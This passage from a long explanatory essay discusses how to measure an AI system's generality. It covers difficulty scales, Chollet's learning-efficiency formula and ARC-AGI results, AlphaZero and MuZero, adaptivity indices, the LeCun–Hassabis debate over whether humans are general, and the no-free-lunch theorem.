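Testers can often measure difficulty without anyone's results by using visible features, such as the size of a maze, the distortion of an image or the number of odours, but they have to choose which features count. Rotating an object makes it harder for people to recognise. Tiny changes to the pixels hardly affect people but can make a neural network fail completely. A scale based on rotation could therefore rank humans and networks differently from one based on pixel changes.

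Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that changing the measure of difficulty can change which system ranks as most general, even when only programs are compared. They tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals. When they measured a flower's difficulty by the share of its ten nearest neighbours that belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they measured it by the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine. The correlation between capability and generality also changed, from −0.32 to 0.11.

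For chess, possible measures of difficulty include the number of pieces and the length of the shortest checkmate. For driving, they include visibility, grip and the number of other road users. These measures don't put chess and driving on one scale, so we could use them to compare two chess engines, or a Waymo with a human driver, but not a chess engine with a Waymo.

#### Results of other agents

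The easiest way to rate the difficulty of any tasks, however different, is to count how many agents fail at them, but the ratings depend on who is in the group. For example, a group might contain ten chess engines and 90 people who can all drive, cook and hold a conversation. If the test consists of these three tasks and superhuman chess, then 90% of the group fails at chess and 10% fails at each of the others. The people look general because they solve all the easy tasks and miss only the hard one, while the engines look extremely specialised because they solve only the hard one.

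With ten people and 90 engines, the results reverse. Chess is now the easy task, since only 10% of the group fails at it, and cooking is hard. The engine solves everything up to a low level of difficulty, so it meets the definition of a fully general agent. Anyone could change the group this way, because software is easy to copy. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn about this effect and prefer difficulty scales that don't depend on a population.

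Using only humans as the group would prevent this manipulation. It would also make the metric human-centred, so Hernández-Orallo calls this option "anthropocentric difficulty" in his notes. The Atari results partly depend on such a choice, because a system passed a game only if it matched the human reference score. We could put chess, driving and cooking on one scale by counting human failures, but which agents look general would then depend on what people find hard.

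### Demand scales for language models

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, proposed reporting generality alongside ability as a standard measure for AI systems. Researchers have since applied difficulty-based measures of generality to language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the single difficulty scale with 18. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

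Each scale has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. A question about which conclusions follow from "all A are B" and three similar statements might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds. The language model GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

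The researchers then tested 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale. At each level, they used only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the questions on that curve correctly. Adding many more questions at level 5 would have pulled this average below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

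The scales can also be used to predict results on individual questions. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make such predictions and measured how well it separated successes from failures, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On familiar kinds of question it scored 0.84, about the same as a program based on a language model, which needs much more computation. On new tasks the simple program scored 0.81 and the language-model program scored 0.79.

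*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extends the results to 21 language models and notes that a model's scores don't change when someone adds other models to the comparison. The engines and people described above could not have swapped places on these scales.

The scales are still partly defined by reference to humans. They measure the amount of work in a question by how long a competent person would need to complete it, and define one kind of knowledge as what most people in a society pick up in everyday life. The cognitive scales draw on animal research and AI as well as human psychology, so they have a wider basis than Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. But in the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that "all taxonomies are culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

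In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues try to avoid this with a test they call human-agnostic, based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal prediction. However, the test is meant for large general-purpose models, and a chess engine cannot take a test of prediction and compressed modelling.

#### Rating an engine or a car

The supplement suggests that researchers could measure a system's generality from its abilities on the 18 scales. For example, they might count the scales on which it reaches level 3. To include Stockfish, they would first need questions that it can accept.

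Suppose researchers rate the difficulty of many chess puzzles and test Stockfish on them. It solves nearly all of them, including the hardest, so its ability in logical reasoning comes out above 5. The researchers then mix the puzzles with other reasoning questions so that chess makes up 1% of the questions at every difficulty level. Stockfish never gets near 50% correct, and the area under its curve falls almost to zero. A language model can answer both kinds of question, so its ability would change much less.

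The scales are based on the assumption that an agent can apply an ability such as logical reasoning to any subject. This is roughly true of people and language models, but not of Stockfish. A checkmate puzzle in shogi, written in symbols, would get nearly the same ratings as one in chess. From Stockfish's results on the chess puzzles, we would expect it to solve both, but it can't read the shogi position. Its inability to understand English, which a defender of the scales could call a separate ability, might explain why it fails the other questions, but not this one.

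Self-driving systems need different scales, because the current ones cover only text. A driving version could rate each recorded situation for visibility, road grip, the number of road users and the time to react. Waymo's system would probably look very general on most of these scales, since it handles the easy conditions and its operational design domain excludes the most slippery roads.

Closed motorway lanes would be an exception. On a clear, dry day with little traffic, a row of cones makes low demands on all four scales, yet Waymo's cars have driven past the cones. As with fortresses, these would count as failures on easy tasks and lower the system's generality within driving. A scale for how unusual a situation is, like the one Zhou and colleagues use for questions, might account for some of these failures. Human drivers could face the same situations in a simulator, and the two sets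 of curves would show whether the humans or the cars cope better as situations become more unusual.

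## Measuring how well a system learns new tasks

Most of the metrics so far measure what an agent can already do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would adapt and still play well, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it. On this view, a system that can't learn new tasks is narrow, however well it performs its existing ones.

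### Chess with changed rules

Chess players have tried part of this experiment. In Chess960, or Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are of little use. Fifteen years after he retired, Kasparov played in a 2020 online Chess960 tournament and drew his game with Carlsen. Skill at ordinary chess doesn't carry over perfectly, though. Carlsen was world champion in standard chess when he lost the final of the first official Chess960 championship to Wesley So in 2019, by 13½ points to 2½.

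We can't tell from these results how much strength a person loses when the rules change, because the opponent faces the same change. To measure that, we would need opponents who had already mastered the new rules.

Stockfish plays Chess960 because its developers added an option for it. It can't play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Programmers had to build a modified version, Fairy-Stockfish, to play games like this. They could keep Stockfish's search and change the rules for moving, winning and scoring. Deep Blue's engineers had built the rules of chess into its chips, so a new rule could have required new hardware.

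A neural network that plays without search might adapt better, because it has learned chess from examples and has no fixed list of rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The 270-million-parameter network learned from about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's top-rated move. The researchers removed unusual positions from the training data, such as those with three white queens, and did not prevent the network from choosing illegal moves. It then played full games of three kinds of chess, including Horde, against five weakened versions of Stockfish (Fairy-Stockfish for Horde) and against people and programs on Lichess.

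| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among the six programs | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The network's playing strength fell much more than its ability to follow the rules. Its tournament ratings imply that it would score about 66% against the middle version of Stockfish in standard chess and 33% in Chess960. In Horde, it won only 31 of its 250 games as White. In made-up positions with as many as 15 white knights, it still chose a legal move 90.2% of the time, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

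On Lichess, the network's rating hardly changed between standard chess and Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches both games the same way, whereas people rely on patterns and memorised openings, so they lose strength in Chess960 too. If so, people share some of the network's difficulty with shuffled pieces. But this evidence is weak, because the two Lichess ratings come from different groups of players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a much larger drop for a smaller network, from a blitz rating of 2054 to 1539 in Chess960 games against other programs.

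The network received no information about the rule changes. When it played Horde as Black, the aim was now to capture every pawn, and a person who hadn't been told this would also have played badly at first. A low score could therefore mean that the learner never found out the goal, rather than that it couldn't reach it, as Legg and Hutter note about tests on animals. Part of Kasparov's advantage over Deep Blue is that he can understand an explanation.

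### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence entirely in terms of learning. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that would also work on other subjects, but we can't assume this about a program.

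Chollet also uses this to answer the complaint that people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. He thinks people who make it confuse the process of acquiring a skill with the product of that process, so others can deny that a chess program is intelligent without changing their standard for intelligence.

Chollet therefore separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. The system takes in practice on a task and produces a program that does the task. Its score is, in words, the average over many tasks of

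$$\text{value of the skill}\times\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

In symbols, with slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system has to reach, and $\omega_T$ is the weight we give to reaching it. $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $p(C)$ is the probability of that course.

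The other three terms compare amounts of information, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The information a task requires is the length of the shortest program that does it well enough. Prior knowledge, $P$, is the share of this information that the system had before it started. Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information it received during practice, as a share of the same total. Repeating a lesson the system has already learned doesn't increase $E$. The difficulty of generalising, $GD$, is the share that the best solution to the practice cases doesn't provide. It is 0 if the practice cases provide all the required information and close to 1 if they provide almost none.

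Some invented values show how the fraction works.

| Agent and task | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, new game | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Slow learner, new game | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Finished chess engine, chess | 1 | 0 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Finished chess engine, any other task | | | | 0 |

The slow learner needs so many practice cases that the cases contain most of the answer. The chess engine has the whole solution to chess from the start and learns nothing. On every other task, no practice gets it to the required level, so it scores 0.

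Suppose there are 1,000 tasks of equal value, with $\omega_T\theta_T=1$. A quick learner who can do half of them averages 1. The engine averages at most 0.001, and another thousand Elo points would affect only the chess term. Strictly, the engine shouldn't get a score, because in Chollet's terms it is a skill program, produced by a system made up of its developers and their training software.

The engine's low score depends on testing a wide range of tasks. If chess were the only task, the engine could score up to 1, four times the slow learner's score. Although the formula penalises built-in knowledge, the engine scores close to 0 because of the other 999 tasks, and someone has to choose those tasks and their weights.

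The formula also has the problems of Kolmogorov complexity, including its dependence on a reference machine, and it leaves out computing time. A short program that searches every line to the end of the game would play perfect chess given enough time, so chess requires little information in this sense. Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately.

### The ARC-AGI tests

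Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical test to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one is meant to help only a little with the next. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format.

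People can solve these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each puzzle that the designers kept.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions at each step. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played it, and 100% means matching or beating the human figure on every level.

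This is close to what Legg and Hutter had in mind, since the player has to discover the rules by acting. The number of actions also measures the player's experience directly, although it doesn't include what the player knew beforehand.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected efficiency in actions to keep distinguishing people from AI.

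The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, from a test of about 500 members of the public. Because the baseline excludes people who failed the level, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the median, an average person would score less than 100%. Astra's result is therefore well above typical human performance.

#### The effect of the interface

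Astra scored 99.9% when its interface, or harness, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Its best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Other models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best listed result |
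|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on best results, so which model looks like the better learner depends on the harness. Much of the difference between harnesses comes from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same kind of change for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from never passing the first level of one game to solving all six levels. Zeng and colleagues raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. For games that went badly, they kept the better of two runs.

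Efficiency also depends on which resource we count. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

#### Learning with fixed weights

These language models can learn a new game without changing their weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. The agent tries a few actions at a time and writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. It keeps everything it learns about a game in its context (the text it is working with) and its own files.

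A trained system can therefore still learn. Stockfish also has fixed weights, but if the rule for how a knight moves changed, it couldn't record the new rule or use it. A chess engine would score 0 on ARC-AGI-3 simply because it can't take the grid as input. It also fails at chess with changed rules, which is a fairer test because it is as close as possible to what the engine was built for.

### AlphaZero and MuZero as training procedures

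The answer changes if we rate the training procedure instead of the player it produces. The 2017 AlphaZero paper by David Silver and colleagues reports how much self-play went into training each of its three players.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero went from playing random moves to beating the strongest chess engine of the day in nine hours of training. No person could do that even in nine years. But AlphaZero used 5,000 special-purpose chips to generate the games it learned from. Someone who plays ten games a day for 30 years plays about 110,000, and AlphaZero needed about 400 times as many. Whether it learns faster than a person therefore depends on whether learning is measured in time or in games.

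AlphaZero's procedure also started with help. Its designers supplied the rules, so the search could look ahead correctly, and a way to represent each game's board and moves. MuZero, its successor, learns its own model for looking ahead. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, who described it in 2020, gave it three connected networks:

$$s^0=h(o),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

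The first function, $h$, turns the program's observations, $o$, into an internal state. The second, $g$, predicts the reward and the next internal state if the program takes action $a^k$. The third, $f$, gives move probabilities and an estimate of the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero must still be given the legal moves in the actual position, but not the board that results from each move.

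This made the procedure much broader. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly outperformed it at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games, with a separate set of networks for each game. In the main Atari experiment, it practised each game for 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The person whose scores are the usual human reference practised each game for about two hours. Later versions needed much less practice. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, beat the human reference score on the median game of a 26-game set after two hours of play.

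Nenad Tomašev and colleagues came closest to Legg and Hutter's thought experiment. In 2020 they worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine altered versions of chess. One had no castling, one let pawns move sideways and one let players capture their own pieces. The researchers used AlphaZero's procedure to train a new network from scratch for each version, and all the networks learned to play very well. They used nothing that an existing network had learned about ordinary chess, whereas Kramnik could use his knowledge of it to discuss the new games.

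The training procedure works for many games, but it is limited to tasks that have a clear score and can be practiced quickly, with little harm from mistakes. A car can't learn to drive by crashing 44 million times on real roads, so Waymo does much of its training in simulation.

A fair comparison with humans should rate either trained players or learning procedures on both sides. But a trained person still has her learning procedure, whereas a copy of Stockfish on a laptop doesn't include the project that trained it.

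### Who does the adapting

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) uses this difference to define narrowness. A system is narrow in a given context if a human makes the necessary changes from outside whenever a change of context requires the system to behave differently. The number of tasks it can do doesn't matter. Goertzel describes the same dependence on humans as a symptom of narrowness, but Kriuk makes it the whole definition. Kriuk also allows degrees, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten.

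Stockfish fits the definition well. It adjusts to a shorter time limit by itself, but a programmer has to change it before it can play by a new rule. Waymo's system adjusts to a detour by itself, but people have to prepare it for a new city and correct it when it fails at closed motorway lanes.

It would be fairer to divide the number of interventions by the number of changes the system meets. The rules of chess hardly ever change, so a copy of Stockfish can run for years without anyone touching it, but streets change all the time, so Waymo's engineers have to keep working on its cars. A simple count therefore ranks the car as much narrower than the engine just because the car works in a less stable environment.

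Kriuk also proposes an adaptivity index for a system $S$ and a range of tasks $\mathcal T$:

$$\alpha(S,\mathcal T)=\left(1-\frac{h}{h_{max}}\right)\rho$$

Here $h$ is the average number of settings a human must choose for each task, $h_{max}$ is the number for a system tuned by hand for that task, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a share of the hand-tuned system's. Suppose the tasks are ten variants of chess, and a hand-tuned engine needs 20 settings for each. The numbers below are invented.

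| System | Settings per variant | Relative performance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, left alone | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stockfish, with programmers adapting it | 15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| AlphaZero's training procedure | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stockfish, on standard chess only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the koala problem, since the engine counts as perfectly adaptive if the only task is the one it already does. Kriuk's full definition excludes this case by requiring the system to reconfigure itself, but the index has no term for reconfiguration. The index also counts every setting equally, whether it is a single number or an entirely new set of rules. Kriuk calls capability and narrowness independent, but the index multiplies by performance, so if two systems need equal help, the weaker one scores as less adaptive. Kriuk accepts that the measure is crude and that developers could game it.

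#### Why most language models count as narrow

Kriuk concludes that large language models are mostly narrow too, because people do the adapting for them. One model can handle a huge range of tasks, such as translating, writing code and summarising legal documents, but people write its prompts, choose what it can look up and train it further when its work changes.

This is far from the word's usual meaning, and it would make every pupil and new employee narrow too. If a written instruction to a language model counts as a human changing it from outside, then so does explaining a rule to a person. Even Kasparov would need to be told if the rules of chess changed. We could avoid this problem by ignoring any information that a capable person would also need. A prompt with the new rules of a game would then not count as human adaptation, but weeks of testing different wordings until the model plays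 properly would.

By that standard, the best language models no longer look narrow on small games. GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game without any instructions. ARC Prize also saw it build its own tools in a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. No human adapted it from one game to the next. People chose the harness, which made a difference of 37 percentage points to its score, but they chose it once for all the games.

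Kriuk distinguishes adaptivity from generality, and each can occur without the other. A program that solves one family of equations could choose all its own settings and still be useless for anything else. A fixed system could have a thousand skills but no way to add another. The second system would be narrower than the first by a metric based only on learning, but far broader by coverage. Kasparov has both properties and Deep Blue has neither, so Legg and Hutter's contrast between them doesn't separate adaptivity from generality.

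### Prior knowledge and human standards

A learning metric seems less tied to human life than a list of human skills, because the tasks can be new to everyone. But a fair comparison has to account for what each learner started with. A chess beginner already understands turns, rules and winning, and knows that a piece stays where she puts it. Some of this knowledge comes from evolution and some from her parents and teachers. Nobody knows how much information it amounts to.

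Language models raise the same problem because they process far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal about games and puzzles, before attempting any ARC puzzles. A model is a very slow learner if we count that text as practice, but it can look faster than most people if we count it as prior knowledge, as we do with a person's schooling. The choice matters less in Chollet's formula, which puts both in the denominator, than in ARC-AGI-3's score, which counts only actions in the game and leaves out everything earlier. Prior knowledge evidently isn't essential for every puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, although the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25% on the private puzzles.

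ARC's designers deal with prior knowledge by requiring only a small set that every test-taker should have. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge and rely only on "Core Knowledge", psychologists' term for what people seem to have from infancy. This includes a grasp of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and other agents' goals. Chollet says he wanted the assumed knowledge to be as close as possible to what humans have innately, and that the test measures a human-like kind of intelligence.

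The test's designers also used people to adjust its difficulty and set its baseline. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A dolphin wouldn't meet that definition, however quickly it learns in the sea. Legg and Hutter give the milder example of rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A rat that had to learn from coloured squares would seem to learn more slowly than it can. ARC Prize also warns that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so Astra's results with those tools aren't comparable with theirs.

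We can avoid most of these choices for a finished chess engine. Its network and rules stay the same however many games it plays, so it learns nothing from practice on any task, in any environment or through any interface. Its score is therefore zero however we weight the tasks, and a person who learns even one task scores higher under any weighting that includes that task. The same is roughly true of a self-driving system between software updates, although the language model inside it might learn a little from context.

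Comparisons between agents that do learn are much less settled. A person, a dolphin, GPT-6 Astra and AlphaZero's training procedure could each rank first, depending on whether we measure learning by the actions, hours, money or information it takes, and on how much of each agent's past we count as practice.

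## Whether humans are general and whether a metric can avoid human standards

Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, but some researchers deny that humans are general. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports his argument that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, that humans are highly specialised, and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion".

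Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted in support of Hassabis.

### The case that humans are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed the argument in 2026 by answering two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as making complex plans and understanding what she sees. They answer that she can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They answer that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution.

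Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says people play worse than programs because they lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some things people find hard, such as chess.

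The Carlsen example is better evidence about capability than about generality. It shows that even the best human is weak at chess compared with a machine. But Carlsen can also do many things that Stockfish can't, and a stronger engine doesn't change that. An agent can be specialised compared with everything that is possible and still be much broader than a chess engine.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argues that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine in this sense. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

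A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program step by step, including Stockfish. But with an early version of its neural network, Stockfish could examine about 50 million positions per second. A person evaluating one position per second, which is faster than anyone can do by hand, would need about 19 months without sleep to do one second of that work. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more generally that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

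Neither side's standard is much use for measuring degrees of narrowness. Hassabis's standard makes a laptop with no software as general as a person, because both could run any program given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard gives everyone a score close to zero. There are $2^{1024}$, or about $1.8\times10^{308}$, possible problems with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. If a person could learn a billion of them and an engine only one, both shares would be practically zero, but the person's would be a billion times larger.

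### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly an agent learns new tasks.

They prefer this goal because they think a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, since no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This objection is reasonable if universal intelligence is a goal, but weaker if it is a metric, because a metric can rank two agents even if neither gets near the maximum.

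Measuring speed of learning also requires a choice of weights. Suppose agent A learns chess in one hour and driving in 100, while agent B takes ten hours for each. B has the shorter average time, 10 hours compared with 50.5, but A has the higher average speed, about 0.5 tasks per hour compared with 0.1. Which agent counts as more adaptable therefore depends on whether we average times or speeds, as well as on which tasks we include.

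SAI also keeps a human standard in its choice of tasks. Half of the definition covers tasks humans can do, and the other half covers tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as options and say the choice is largely separate from their argument. The choice would be central to a metric of narrowness, because it determines which of the countless tasks humans can't do should count, and both options depend on what people want.

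### The argument that every weighting is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a problem for any metric, whether or not humans are specialists. They imagine dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type, scoring a system on all of them and combining the scores. The formula might give a low total to any system that fails badly at something important. Model X could then rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gave a very different answer.

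They also ask why humans should be the standard rather than apes, which presumably have general intelligence too. They argue that trying to weight every task and environment fairly would either be hopeless or produce one of many equally plausible composite measures.

The earlier metrics support this worry, because their rankings could reverse if we changed the pass mark, the grouping of tasks or the reference machine. Giving every possible problem the same weight would avoid the need to choose weights, but a well-known theorem shows that it would also remove the differences we want to measure.

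### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search in 1997. It concerns a searcher looking for good values of an unknown function. The searcher picks a point, finds out the value there, and can use what it has learned to pick the next point. The numbers of possible points and values are finite, and only new points count. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that any two searchers, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$, then have the same total performance:

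$$\sum_f\mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,\mathcal A)=\sum_f\mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,\mathcal B)$$

The sum covers every possible function $f$. Here $m$ is the number of points tried, and $\Phi$ is any measure of performance based on the values found.

In a small example, each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, and a searcher may open two. A fixed searcher always opens boxes 1 and 2. An adaptive searcher opens box 1, then opens box 2 if box 1 has a prize and box 3 if it doesn't.

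| Boxes with prizes | Prizes found by the fixed searcher | Prizes found by the adaptive searcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Both searchers find an average of one prize. If passing requires at least one prize, both pass in six of the eight cases, so they also have the same coverage. Whatever a searcher finds in box 1, box 2 has a prize in half of the remaining cases, and so does box 3. When every case has equal weight, earlier results give no information about the next box, so no strategy can use them to find more prizes on average.

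The searchers perform differently if we exclude the two cases where neighbouring boxes always differ (a prize in box 2 only, and prizes in boxes 1 and 3). The adaptive searcher then finds seven prizes in the remaining six cases, and the fixed searcher finds six. In the two excluded cases, the adaptive searcher finds one prize and the fixed searcher finds two. Any searcher that does better than another on one set of problems does worse by the same amount on the rest.

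Wolpert proves that all searchers also tie if we average evenly over every possible weighting of the problems. A searcher that does better than another under some weightings must therefore do worse under others. He uses equal weights only as a tool to show that a searcher's success depends on how well it matches the problems it's given. Without an assumption about the problems, we couldn't even justify walking downhill to find the lowest point in a landscape, because on average walking uphill would work just as well.

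#### What the theorem leaves out

The rule that only new points count greatly affects how people compare with engines. Suppose instead that a searcher may open the same box again, and that each box refills with whatever it held before. A person who opens box 1, then opens it again if it had a prize or tries box 2 if it didn't, averages 1.25 prizes over the eight cases. A searcher that ignores prizes, as Stockfish ignores rewards, averages 1. The person does better, even though every case has equal weight, because a box that held a prize will hold one again. If every sequence of prizes were equally likely, she would average 1 too.

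Searchers usually don't tie when only some of the problems are included, even if those problems have equal weights. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, all searchers tie only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values among the points always gives a problem in the set. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of cases have this property. With five boxes, 63 of about 4.3 billion do. They add that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

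Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, emphasise that almost all theoretically possible datasets have no short description, while real-world data usually do. With 1,000 boxes, for example, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description shorter than 990 bits. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple data, and show that networks designed for one field, such as vision, can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. They conclude that separate problems don't necessarily need specialised learners.

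Wolpert would call the preference for short descriptions an assumption about which problems are likely, so the preference is consistent with the theorem. But he also warns that we have to show that the distribution of real problems favours the particular agent we think is better, not just that it is uneven.

This limits how far the theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that true generality isn't feasible. The theorem rules out an agent that beats all others on every problem. They also expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at each than a specialist, but the theorem can't establish that because these tasks aren't a random sample of all possible problems. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure. Waymo's EMMA model, for example, improved at three driving tasks when it learned them together.

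### The ugly duckling theorem

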